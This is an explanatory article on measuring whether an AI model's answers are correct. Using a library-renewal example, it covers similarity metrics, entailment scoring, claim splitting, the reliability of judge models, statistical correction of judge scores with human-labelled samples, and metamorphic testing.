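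Embedding similarity can capture the relation between "late" and "overdue". An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts used in similar ways tend to get similar lists. For two lists *u* and *v*, the usual score is the cosine of the angle between them, *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which is 1 when they point the same way. BERTScore does this word by word, pairing each word with its closest counterpart in the other text. The paraphrase should score better with these methods. But "Yes, you can renew an overdue book even if somebody else has reserved it" reverses the condition and is still likely to score very high, because it has the same topic and nearly the same words.

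These errors can change which assistant looks best. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave several models the legal texts needed to answer real questions about Korean fire-safety rules, then compared their answers with the fire agency's official ones. ROUGE-L scored Qwen3-8B at 39.0 and GPT-4o at 26.5, but a judge model that checked the answers for factual correctness and completeness accepted only 18% of Qwen's and 59% of GPT-4o's. BERTScore ranked GPT-4o above Qwen, but it also ranked a 1.5-billion-parameter model above a 7.8-billion-parameter one whose answers the judge accepted almost twice as often. Judge models make mistakes too, but when people checked this one's verdicts on GPT-4o, most of its errors were rejections of good answers, so correcting them would widen GPT-4o's lead.

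### Entailment in both directions

To detect a reversed condition, a program has to compare what two statements imply. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A natural language inference model takes two statements and estimates the probability of each of three outcomes: the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

In September 2026 Yotkova and colleagues, who devised the eight ordered classes of answer, published a metric built on this, called Context-Aware Precision or CAP. A small language model first rewrites the question and each answer as a single statement, since "Yes" on its own entails very little. An inference model then compares the two statements in both directions. For each direction,

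*D* = *P*(entailment) + 0.30 *P*(neutral),

and the two combine as

CAP = 0.85 *D*(reference → answer) + 0.15 *D*(answer → reference).

The score in the heavily weighted direction is high when the reference supports everything in the answer, and the score in the other direction is high when the answer covers everything in the reference.

To test the metric, Yotkova and colleagues used 7,827 answers from the eight classes. They paired answers from different classes and counted how often a metric scored the better answer higher, where guessing would be right half the time. They also compared average scores for 25 pairs of classes in which one class should score higher than the other.

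| Metric | What it compares | Answer pairs ranked correctly | Class averages in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Runs of words | 51.6% | 14 of 25 |
| METEOR | Words, including stems and synonyms | 53.7% | 12 of 25 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest shared sequence | 55.4% | 12 of 25 |
| BERTScore | Embeddings of words | 56.2% | 11 of 25 |
| COMET | Embeddings, trained on ratings of translations | 61.1% | 9 of 25 |
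| CAP | Entailment in both directions | 77.7% | 4 of 25 |

CAP is clearly the best of these, and BLEU is barely better than chance. The comparison does not include a judge model, so it can't show whether CAP would beat one.

One of CAP's errors is serious for the library. The probabilities below are invented, but the calculation is CAP's own.

| Library answer | Reference → answer | Answer → reference | CAP |
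|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, the library does renew overdue books." | entailment 0.90, neutral 0.08, *D* = 0.924 | entailment 0.10, neutral 0.85, *D* = 0.355 | 0.84 |
| "Yes, if nobody else has reserved the book. You can renew an expired card too." | entailment 0.10, neutral 0.88, *D* = 0.364 | entailment 0.96, neutral 0.03, *D* = 0.969 | 0.45 |
| "Yes, if nobody else has reserved the book, and renewing cancels your fine." | entailment 0.05, neutral 0.60, *D* = 0.230 | entailment 0.96, neutral 0.03, *D* = 0.969 | 0.34 |

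The answer that leaves out the reservation rule scores almost twice as high as the complete one. The reference supports everything in the incomplete answer, and the missing rule affects only the direction that carries 15% of the weight. The complete answer loses most of its marks because the reference doesn't mention cards.

Yotkova and colleagues report the same artefact. Partial answers averaged 83.6 out of 100 and correct answers with valid additions averaged 50.1, and CAP put such a pair in the intended order only 16% of the time. Reversing the weights would fix the invented example, scoring the incomplete answer 0.44 and the complete one 0.88, but it would also raise the answer with the false remark about the fine to 0.86. A single weight can reduce tolerance of omissions only by increasing tolerance of additions, and the library needs to keep both low.

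The artefact may be smaller in practice. A language model wrote the test answers and was told to make each partial answer a strict subset of the reference. Real incomplete answers probably follow the reference less neatly. When people sorted real answers from three models into the classes, partial answers still scored higher on average for Gemini 2.0 Flash (48.9 against 44.1), but slightly lower for the other two.

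CAP can also give low scores to correct answers that differ from the reference. If neither statement bears on the other, *D* is about 0.30 in both directions, so CAP is too. The correct answer "Press Renew in your account and the site will tell you" could easily get that score, but so could "You can renew your card at any time", which doesn't answer the question. In the test, correct alternatives averaged 36.7, slightly below correct answers with false additions.

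The rewriting step can fail too. On questions that came with several sentences of context, people judged 33% of the rewritten statements unusable and found that another 10% had changed the meaning. Short questions can also cause problems. Unless somebody adds the reader's account to "Can I renew it if it's late?", the rewritten statement will still contain "it", and the inference model can't determine whether that means the book or the card.

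### Splitting an answer into claims

A long answer may contain a dozen statements, and a single score for all of them is hard to interpret. FActScore, introduced in 2023, breaks a text into atomic facts, each small enough to be simply true or false, and verifies them one at a time. In outline, a language model lists the claims, a search finds relevant passages in a trusted source, and a model decides whether the passages support each claim. The score is

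factual precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer.

This method needs only a source, not a reference answer, and it shows which sentence to repair. It can also separate additions from omissions if evaluators split both the standard and the answer into points. The library's standard has two required points: readers can renew an overdue book, and a reservation prevents renewal.

| Library answer | Claims the rules support | Required points covered |
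|---|---|---|
| "Yes, the library does renew overdue books." | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| "Yes, if nobody else has reserved the book. You can renew an expired card too." | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| "Yes, if nobody else has reserved the book, and renewing cancels your fine." | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| "You can renew an expired card at any time." | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |

With both columns, the incomplete answer no longer scores higher than the complete one. Yotkova and colleagues suggest scoring entailment over smaller pieces for this reason, though they haven't tested it. Factual precision measures only the first column, so an assistant could get a perfect score by making one safe statement and leaving out everything else, or by answering a different question.

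Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs. Suppose an answer explains the rule for cards and then says, "You can renew it at any time." That sentence is true if "it" means a card and false if it means a book, so the verdict depends on which one the splitting model substitutes for "it".

True claims can mislead in combination. An assistant might write, "You can renew before you pay your fine. Once you have renewed, the book is no longer overdue." Both sentences may be accurate, but many readers would conclude that they no longer owe anything. Checking each claim separately will not catch this error, because the reader infers the false claim and the assistant never states it. Somebody has to consider what a reader would believe after reading the whole answer, as the library's third criterion requires for reservations.

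### Checking answers at a Dutch support desk

AFAS, a Dutch software company, received almost 112,000 support questions in 2023. Its 70 support staff used a chatbot to draft answers from the help pages and checked each draft before a customer saw it. In *Is Our Chatbot Telling Lies?*, Lassche, Overeem and Rastogi (2024) tried to automate part of that check without reference answers or a judge model.

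They first studied how staff made the decision. Lassche spent a day with an employee who had 12 years' experience, and the team read staff's reasons for rejecting drafts among 500 responses. Staff wanted an answer to be true, related to the question and complete. The automated score covers only truth. They reasoned that a customer can ask a follow-up question after an incomplete answer but may act on a false one. This argument is less convincing for the library, where a reader who has never heard of the reservation rule wouldn't know to ask about it.

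Lassche then worked through rated answers by hand and built a decision tree of the mistakes, which the team used to derive checks that a program could run. For example, the program looks for menu items and buttons that aren't in the help pages, and for pairs of subjects and verbs that never occur together there. It adds up the results into a score from 1 to 5. Regardless of the sum, an answer that mentions a nonexistent menu item gets 1, and one that copies a set of instructions almost word for word gets 5.

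The team built the checks using 79 answers that staff had rated for truth, then tested them on 154 later answers. The program scored only answers to yes-or-no questions and requests for instructions. It gave the lowest score to 55% of the answers that staff had rated very untrue. But it scored 36% of the very untrue answers above the midpoint, including 18% that got full marks because they contained copied instructions, which can be accurate without applying to the customer's situation. Of the answers that staff had rated very true, 21% scored below the midpoint. These figures are rough. The percentages for the very untrue answers are all multiples of one eleventh, so there may have been as few as 11 such answers.

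The remaining errors resemble those of claim splitting. Some answers were right in general but wrong for the particular customer, such as a nursing organisation subject to different laws. Staff also marked down some true answers because they knew a better solution that wasn't in the help pages.

AFAS put the scorer into its system and began testing whether some answers could go straight to customers. Fransen (2026), in *New framework verifies AI-generated chatbot answers*, reports that a journal published the work in December 2025 and that the method could save up to 15,000 working hours a year. This projection depends on how many untrue answers the company would accept. Newer language tools would probably improve the checks. In 2024, the scores matched staff ratings better when the team first translated the Dutch answers into English (a correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.28 without translation).

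### How a judge model reaches a verdict

A judge model receives the question, the answer, marking instructions and usually a reference answer or rubric. It writes a verdict, often after some reasoning. It can accept a paraphrase, recognise a correct alternative and use the reader's account page if the prompt includes it.

A model's verdict on the same answer can change between runs when the software samples it by probability. If "correct" has a probability of 0.6 and "incorrect" has 0.4, about four runs in ten will return "incorrect". Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* by having 12 models rate responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each, without reference answers. The most consistent models gave their most frequent score 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent 40–50%.

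Scores also bunched near the top of the scale. Llama 3 70B, rating from 1 to 5, gave two responses the same score in 42.5% of pairs where GPT-4 had preferred one of them. These are older models, and the ratings measured general quality, so current models judging against a definite standard may well be more consistent.

One remedy is to use the probabilities themselves. If *p*(*i*) is the probability of score *i*, the weighted score is

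*S* = Σ *i* *p*(*i*).

If a judge gives a rating of 3 a probability of 0.2, 4 a probability of 0.5 and 5 a probability of 0.3, its weighted score is 4.1 on every run. Girrbach and colleagues found that weighted scores usually matched or beat ordinary ratings at identifying the better of two responses. If the supplier doesn't reveal the probabilities, evaluators can average the ratings from several runs instead.

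A model judge's scores can depend on how the prompt is worded, even when repeat runs largely agree. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, had models judge whether later papers had answered 90 research questions in astronomy, choosing from four labels. With sampling off, two repeat runs still changed 3% and 7% of the labels. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning had a larger effect, with a kappa of 0.68 between the old and new labels. When neutral codes replaced the label names but the definitions stayed the same, kappa was lower, at 0.57. Label names such as "answered" apparently influenced the judgments in addition to the definitions, so evaluators should use the same wording when they compare two versions of an assistant.

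### When a judge departs from the standard

Giving a judge the reference answer does not guarantee that the judge will use it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 models as judges by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. The judges had to decide whether an answer matched the reference they were given, regardless of what they had learned elsewhere. Each question had one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. In one case, the judge rejected an answer naming Lando Norris even though the reference also named him.

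Randomly replacing the reference answers to a set of science questions with others of the same type cut GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 98.5% to 49.8%. Half of the answers matched the new reference, so rejecting every answer would have scored 50%. The loss nearly vanished when the replacement agreed with the judge's prior knowledge, which is good evidence that conflict with that knowledge caused it. Firmer instructions to follow the reference reduced the loss from 48.7 percentage points to 34.1. Asking the judge to reason step by step raised it to 66.2.

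This failure has become much rarer in at least some newer models. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the same test, and a version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason before answering lost 13.8, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. A judge is unlikely to have strong beliefs about one library's reservation rule, but it may well have learned that libraries generally want fines paid before a renewal. It could then mark an answer wrong for correctly telling a reader at this library to renew first. The library can check for this by reversing a rule in the reference answer and seeing whether the verdicts reverse too.

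Judges can also give credit for work that only looks right. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) had four models mark 224 solutions from real high-school mathematics exams, using a rubric with marks for each step. No model gave the expert's exact score on more than 38% of the solutions, while a second person who marked 50 of them matched the expert on 82%. The models were off by two marks or more at least 26% of the time.

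The team examined 64 such cases from Gemini 3 Pro, one of the better markers. In 26 of them, the disagreement was over how serious an error was. The model often gave partial credit for reasoning that the student had not written. In another 20, it missed gaps in the logic that people penalised. An answer about renewals that mentions fines, reservations and due dates in a sensible order could be marked just as generously, even if it gets the rule wrong.

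The same models did better at scoring solutions written by other models, where Gemini 3 Pro's exact matches with the expert's scores rose from 38% to 68%. The higher figure is more relevant to the library because an assistant's answers are also written by a model. However, about a third of Gemini 3 Pro's scores on these solutions still differed from the expert's.

Other judges are too strict. Chae and colleagues had two people check GPT-4o's verdicts on its own answers about fire safety. The two people agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88), and they agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on 88.3% of answers.

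| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

People accepted 72% of the answers and the judge 62%, so the judge understated accuracy by 10 percentage points. It failed 15% of the answers people accepted but passed only 3% of those they rejected. Many of the wrongly failed answers gave more detail than a short official reply, and the judge counted the extra detail as a fault. The library's reference answer is also a single sentence, so the judge's marking instructions should allow true additions.

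A strict judge like this can still be useful if it passes few bad answers, because staff can concentrate on the ones it fails. A lenient judge is harder to work with because its mistakes are scattered among the answers it has passed.

### Three people and a judge on 43 answers

*Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a case close to the library's, a chatbot that tells university students how to postpone an exam. It retrieves passages from policy documents and answers with a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. Three people scored its answers to 43 questions on a scale of 0 to 2 for correctness, and separately for groundedness, meaning whether the documents supported the answer. GPT-5.4 then scored the answers using the same rubric and three worked examples in its prompt.

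The people agreed reasonably well on correctness, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.687. Kappa between the judge and the people's median score was only 0.144. Alpha and kappa are different statistics, but the average kappa between pairs of people was 0.60, also far above the judge's. The judge's score matched the people's exactly on 18 of the 43 answers, and its average score was higher, at 1.44 against 1.24.

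The judge did better on groundedness, with a kappa of 0.400. Comparing an answer with a passage in the prompt is easier than deciding whether the answer is right for the student. A judge's good record at checking whether documents support an answer therefore doesn't show that it judges correctness well.

The chatbot used a compressed model, which stores its numbers less precisely so that it can run on cheaper hardware. When the team scored answers from the full-precision version, the judge matched people on 30 of 43, and kappa rose to 0.463. People's average score rose from 1.24 to 1.43, but the judge's rose much less, because it had already scored the weaker answers higher than people did. A university that relied on the judge would have underestimated how much answer quality it lost by choosing the compressed version.

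The two versions also ran on different services with different software, so compression may not explain the whole change. Both kappas are uncertain because they are based on 43 answers. Still, the judge was least accurate on the version that students would use.

### Judges that agree with one another

Agreement among machine judges does not show that they are as reliable as people, though measuring it takes less of people's time than comparing a judge with people. Farinas and colleagues measured agreement among judges from three companies on the full-precision model's answers. The judges' alpha for correctness was 0.711, slightly higher than the 0.643 among the three people, but the kappa between GPT-5.4 and the people on those answers was 0.463.

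Mao's astronomy study, published in August 2026, shows a much wider gap. Two people independently labelled the 90 questions, as did five models.

| Who is compared | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| The two people | 0.17 |
| Each model with the professional annotators | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Each model with the non-expert | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

The "person" in the second row was a professional annotation team, which supplied one set of labels. The two most recent models, from different companies, labeled 67 of the 90 questions identically. Their agreement is close to "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale, but neither model agreed with the professionals much better than the non-expert did.

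Models may agree because they learned similar habits from similar text. The ten raters who all think that renewing cancels the fine have the same problem, but it is harder to notice when the raters are models from different companies. Two older models in the study reached an even higher kappa of 0.71, and this seems to be largely because both almost never used the label "answered". They chose it two and four times in 90, while another judge chose it 25 times.

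These results don't show that the models were wrong, because people agreed with each other too little (a kappa of 0.17) to provide a dependable standard for comparison. Deciding whether a scientific question has been resolved is also harder than applying a loan rule. Mao blames the definitions of the labels, which seems right. If so, no amount of agreement among models could have fixed those definitions, and anyone who saw the models' kappa of 0.60 without also asking people would have missed the problem.

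Another of Mao's tests would be easy for the library to copy. The main judge found relevant progress on 74% of the questions. When Mao gave it evidence retrieved for a different question, that figure should have dropped to almost zero, but it was still 20%. The library could pair each question with an answer to a different question and count how many of these mismatched pairs the judge passes. This needs no human labels, and a judge that passes many of the pairs is unfit for the job even if it agrees well with other judges.

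Judges rank systems more reliably than they measure how often a system is right. None of the three judges that Mao used for this check reversed any of the study's main comparisons between systems, although some found ties. The three judges in the student-policy study put seven models in nearly the same order. A judge that is equally lenient with every system will still rank them correctly, but unequal leniency can distort the comparison. The judge of the compressed chatbot was more lenient with the weaker version, which made the difference between the versions look smaller.

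The library would therefore need people to label a sample of answers from the version it intends to use, and a new sample when that version changes. These labels can also help correct the judge's scores on the other answers.

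## Correcting machine scores with a human-labelled sample

Suppose the library's judge model passes 80% of 1,000 answers. This pass rate will usually differ from the share of answers that are correct. Wrong answers that the judge passes raise the rate, correct answers that it fails lower it, and the two kinds of error cancel out only if they happen to be equal in number. To correct the rate, the library needs a calibration sample, a set of answers that both people and the judge have assessed.

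The calibration sample gives two rates:

- **Sensitivity** (*s*) is the share of correct answers that the judge passes.
- **Specificity** (*c*) is the share of incorrect answers that the judge fails.

People label 200 separate answers and find 150 correct and 50 incorrect. The judge passes 141 of the 150, so *s* is 0.94, and fails 30 of the 50, so *c* is 0.60. It agrees with people on 85.5% of the answers, even though it passes 40% of the incorrect ones.

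### Deriving the correction

Write *θ* for the true share of correct answers and *p* for the pass rate. The judge passes a fraction *s* of the correct answers and a fraction 1 − *c* of the incorrect ones, so

*p* = *sθ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *θ*) = (*s* + *c* − 1)*θ* + (1 − *c*).

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judge models. For the library, the estimator gives (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.94 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.54, or 74%.

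The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes wrong answers as often as right ones. Raw scores shrink differences in accuracy by this factor. With a *J* of 0.54, an assistant whose accuracy improves by 10 percentage points gains only 5.4 points in its pass rate. This judge overstates the accuracy of any assistant that is right less than 87% of the time and understates it for more accurate ones.

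All three inputs are estimates, and the uncertainty in each one carries over into the result. With *n* answers scored by the judge alone, *m*₁ labelled correct and *m*₀ labelled incorrect, the variance is approximately

Var(*θ*) = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *θ*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)².

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 | 0.000160 |
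| Specificity | 0.259² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 50 | 0.000322 |
| Sensitivity | 0.741² × 0.94 × 0.06 / 150 | 0.000206 |
| Sum | | 0.000688 |
| Sum divided by 0.54² | | 0.00236 |

The square root of 0.00236 is 0.0486, and 1.96 times that is about 9.5 percentage points, so the approximate 95% interval runs from 65% to 84%. Someone who ignored the judge's errors would report 78% to 82%. (Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend a small-sample adjustment that gives 64% to 83% here.)

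Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the 50 incorrect answers. If the judge had failed 25 of them instead of 30, specificity would be 0.50 and the estimate would drop six points to 68% (0.30 / 0.44). Running the judge on 100,000 answers would narrow the interval only slightly, to between 66% and 82%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference takes a more direct route. It measures how far the judge's pass rate differs from people's on the labelled answers and subtracts the difference:

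*θ* = *p* − (judge's pass rate on labelled answers − people's pass rate on labelled answers).

Suppose the library drew its 200 labelled answers at random from the same assistant's output. The judge passed 161 of them (80.5%) and people passed 150 (75%), so the judge's pass rate was 5.5 points too high. Subtracting this from the judge's overall pass rate gives an estimate of 74.5%. The variance of the estimate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* plus the variance of the judge's errors divided by the number of labels, where a wrongly passed answer counts as +1 and a wrongly failed one as −1. This gives 0.00016 + 0.142/200 = 0.00087.

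A refinement called PPI++ chooses how much to rely on the judge:

*θ* = people's pass rate + *λ*(*p* − judge's pass rate on labelled answers).

Setting *λ* to 1 gives the ordinary version, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The variance here is lowest when *λ* is about 0.54.

| Method, with the same 200 labels | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 80% | 78% to 82% |
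| Rogan-Gladen | 74% | 65% to 84% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 74.5% | 69% to 80% |
| PPI++ | 75% | 70% to 80% |
| Human labels alone, no judge | 75% | 69% to 81% |

The last row shows that, with a random sample, the library would learn more from the 200 labels alone than from using them in the Rogan-Gladen formula, which ignores that 150 of the 200 were correct. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that, with random labelling and large samples, Rogan-Gladen is always less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. On real votes between pairs of chatbots, with people's verdicts available for a tenth of the data, 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen.

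Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested 56 pairings of a model and a judge on multiple-choice questions. Only six would have needed fewer human labels with the Rogan-Gladen correction than with people checking a random sample, even under ideal conditions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its scores would still have taken four times as many human labels as checking a random sample.

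Rogan-Gladen is preferable when the share of correct answers in the labelled sample differs from the share in the answers being scored. Suppose a new version of the library's assistant gets only half its answers right, and the judge still passes 94% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. The judge will then pass 67% overall. Rogan-Gladen with the old labels gives exactly 50%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 5.5-point correction from the old labels and gives 61.5%. Rogan-Gladen is also preferable if the library built its calibration sample with fixed numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

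Where random labels are available, the judge's contribution is useful but modest. In a case study in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), 100 labelled conversations plus the judge were worth 143 to 157 labelled conversations without it. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for planning:

effective labels = *m* / (1 − *ρ*²(1 − *m*/*N*)),

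where *m* is the number of labelled answers, *N* the total number and *ρ* the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. The library's *ρ*² is 0.35, so its 200 labels are worth about 282. Arawjo suggests aiming for at least 0.4 and dropping the judge below 0.2. High agreement is no excuse for skipping the correction. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings of a difference between two systems about 37% of the time, where the test should have produced 5%.

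### Drawing and dividing the labels

People should label answers drawn at random from those the library wants to score. Sampling mostly answers that the judge failed will turn up more wrong answers, but it leaves out wrong answers that the judge passed, which makes specificity look too high. Anyone who samples this way has to weight each label by the inverse of the answer's probability of selection.

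The labelled answers must also be separate from those used to write or adjust the judge's instructions. Changing the prompt after looking at even a few disagreements will make the judge seem better on those answers than it is elsewhere. Arawjo recommends 30 or more labels for each system compared, and treats 15 as the minimum. For the Rogan-Gladen correction, the numbers of correct and incorrect answers matter more than the total. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, 30 random labels will include about three incorrect answers, far too few to estimate specificity.

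The library can improve on a simple random sample by first sorting answers into groups, such as those about books, cards and fines, and sampling each group in proportion to its size. Choi and colleagues simulated this with groups based on GPT-5.5's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points under proportional sampling, whereas a simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8. Labelling the same number of answers from every group gave an error of 4.6, which is worse than not grouping them at all.

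The library could also choose how many correct and incorrect answers to include in its sample, but this is worthwhile mainly if it already has a stock of labelled answers. Without that stock, it would have to label more than 300 answers to find the 84 incorrect ones it needs. The best split of its 200 labels would be about 116 correct and 84 incorrect, which would narrow the interval from ±9.5 points to ±9.0. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest a pilot with ten of each to see where the judge is weaker.

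### When the assistant changes

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the assistant whose answers are graded as well as on the judge. Suppose a new assistant is right 74% of the time, as before, but its mistakes are more convincing, so the judge catches 40% of them instead of 60%. The pass rate rises to 85%. Correcting it with the old rates gives 84%, so the library would announce a ten-point improvement even though accuracy hadn't changed.

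*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case on biology questions from a multiple-choice test. The judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma's answers were slightly more accurate.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
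| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration sample for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, a sample for each | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, a sample for each | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing one calibration sample between the models produced a much larger error than making no correction, because dividing by a small *J* magnifies any mismatch. PPI++ correctly identified the better model but overstated its lead. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model and treating a clear difference as a warning, but the lack of a clear difference doesn't establish that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the two values of *J* were statistically indistinguishable, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically tied.

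*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the scores in each of two experimental conditions with 48 labelled rows, and the interval for the difference between the conditions ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points. More labels would narrow that interval, but the result would still depend on the assumption that the scorer behaves the same way on the labelled rows as on the rows being evaluated.

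### Two corrections in practice

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, May 2026) measured how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. GPT-5.4 judged whether the criticisms matched in each of 65,704 pairs. On 164 pairs labelled by hand, it had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, and the team used these values to apply the Rogan-Gladen correction. They reported that AI reviewers' criticisms matched each other 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers' criticisms.

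The corrected figures imply that the judge matched roughly 21% of the AI pairs and 6% of the human ones. The correction barely changed the first figure but nearly halved the second, because when few pairs truly match, a false-match rate of 3.2% accounts for about half of the matches found. The published percentages are consistent with three false matches among 94 non-matching pairs. One more false match would have lowered the corrected human figure to about 2.2%, and one fewer would have raised it to 4.6%. Kim and colleagues rightly included this uncertainty in their intervals.

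Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, reports a correction that failed in August 2026. A judge model checked whether films recommended by four language models existed in a catalogue. In the calibration sample for that catalogue, people had labelled only three films as missing, and three of the four corrected rates of missing films were negative. Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main result.

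Judging from the published figures, the judge seems to have made one mistake on that catalogue, calling one of about 40 listed films missing, which implies a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. Three of the models had raw rates between 0.6% and 2.0%, so subtracting 2.5 points made those rates negative. The three missing films were also too few to estimate how often the judge calls a missing film listed, since a judge guessing at random would get all three right one time in eight.

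A corrected accuracy below 0% or above 100% is a sign that the error rates don't fit the data, and resetting it to the nearest limit hides the problem. Sampling error doesn't always explain such values. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracies exceeded 100%, and for 28 of those the whole interval was above 100%, so the paper uses the corrected accuracies only to diagnose the correction.

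### Errors in the human labels

Both methods treat people's labels as the truth, so the raters' errors carry over into the corrected score. Suppose raters pass every correct answer but also accept 30% of the wrong ones, roughly as Wen and colleagues' students did with programs before the model's extra training. If an assistant is right 70% of the time, those raters will pass 79% of its answers. When the answers to be labelled are chosen at random, both corrected scores will approach 79% as labels are added, and the interval will narrow around that figure instead of the true 70%.

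Choi and colleagues show that the same formula can also correct the human labels if someone has measured the raters' own sensitivity and specificity against more reliable verdicts. The library could get those verdicts by having its third librarian check a random sample of all the labels. Without them, the library can't tell from one label per answer how often the raters are wrong, and any mistake the raters and the judge share will count in the calibration sample as evidence that the judge is accurate.

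## Testing answers when nobody has the answer key

Every correction so far has needed people to label answers, and the library can afford a few hundred labels at most. Its chat logs may hold tens of thousands of questions whose answers nobody has checked. A program can find some errors in these answers by asking the assistant related questions and comparing the replies. If the assistant tells one reader that the library renews overdue books and tells another, in the same situation, that it never does, the program can detect that at least one answer is wrong without having the loan rules.

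This is metamorphic testing, which three software researchers proposed in 1998 to get around the test oracle problem, according to Terragni's *From Untestable to Testable* (2026).

### Four relations for the library's assistant

Write *f*(*x*) for the assistant's answer to an input *x*. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication from an input relation *R*ᵢ to an output relation *R*ₒ:

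*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)), with *n* at least 2.

In metamorphic testing, if two inputs are related in a specified way, a correct assistant's outputs must also be related in a specified way. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes this relation as a necessary condition for correctness. A violation therefore indicates a fault, but outputs that satisfy the relation may still all be wrong. To run a test, the tester chooses a source question, turns it into a follow-up question, puts both to the assistant, and checks whether the answers satisfy the relation.

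In the library example, *x* includes the question, the reader's account page and the loan rules, and only the intended part may change between the two runs. Let *x*₀ be the source question, "Can I renew it if it's late?" Let *d*(*x*) be the answer's rule for renewing the late item, such as "unless reserved" or "never", and let *w*(*x*) be the answer's opening yes or no. The four relations below are invented.

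| Relation | Follow-up question | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | *x*₁: "If it's late, can I still renew it?" | *d*(*x*₁) = *d*(*x*₀) |
| Negation | *x*₂: "Is it against the rules to renew it if it's late?" | *w*(*x*₂) ≠ *w*(*x*₀) and *d*(*x*₂) = *d*(*x*₀) |
| Irrelevant addition | *x*₃: "Good morning, I hope you're well. Can I renew it if it's late?" | *d*(*x*₃) = *d*(*x*₀) |
| Changed fact | *x*₄: "Someone else has reserved it. Can I renew it if it's late?" | *d*(*x*₄) ≠ *d*(*x*₀) |

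Negated questions need careful wording. If someone asks "So I can't renew it?", "Yes, you can" and "No, you can" are both natural replies with the same meaning, so a program that compared their first words would wrongly report a fault.

Suppose the assistant always says that an overdue book can never be renewed. It passes the paraphrase and irrelevant-addition tests, and it passes the negation test if it answers "Yes, it's against the rules." It fails only the changed-fact test, because its answer should have changed with the reservation and didn't. If the assistant instead tells every reader to pay the fine first, but correctly refuses when someone has reserved the book, it passes all four tests even though the library has no such rule about fines.

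This method still requires some prior knowledge. Whoever wrote that relation had to know that reservations matter, which is part of the loan rules. But one relation can test any number of questions about late books, whereas a reference answer covers only one.

### What 560,000 tests found

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni searched 1,024 papers for relations used to test language software. They found 191 different relations in 44 papers, covering 24 kinds of task. Most specify that the output should stay the same after a change to the input, such as a paraphrase, a typing error or an added sentence. Others specify that the output should change. For example, if a program identifies A as the parent of B, swapping the two names in the input should make it identify B as the parent of A.

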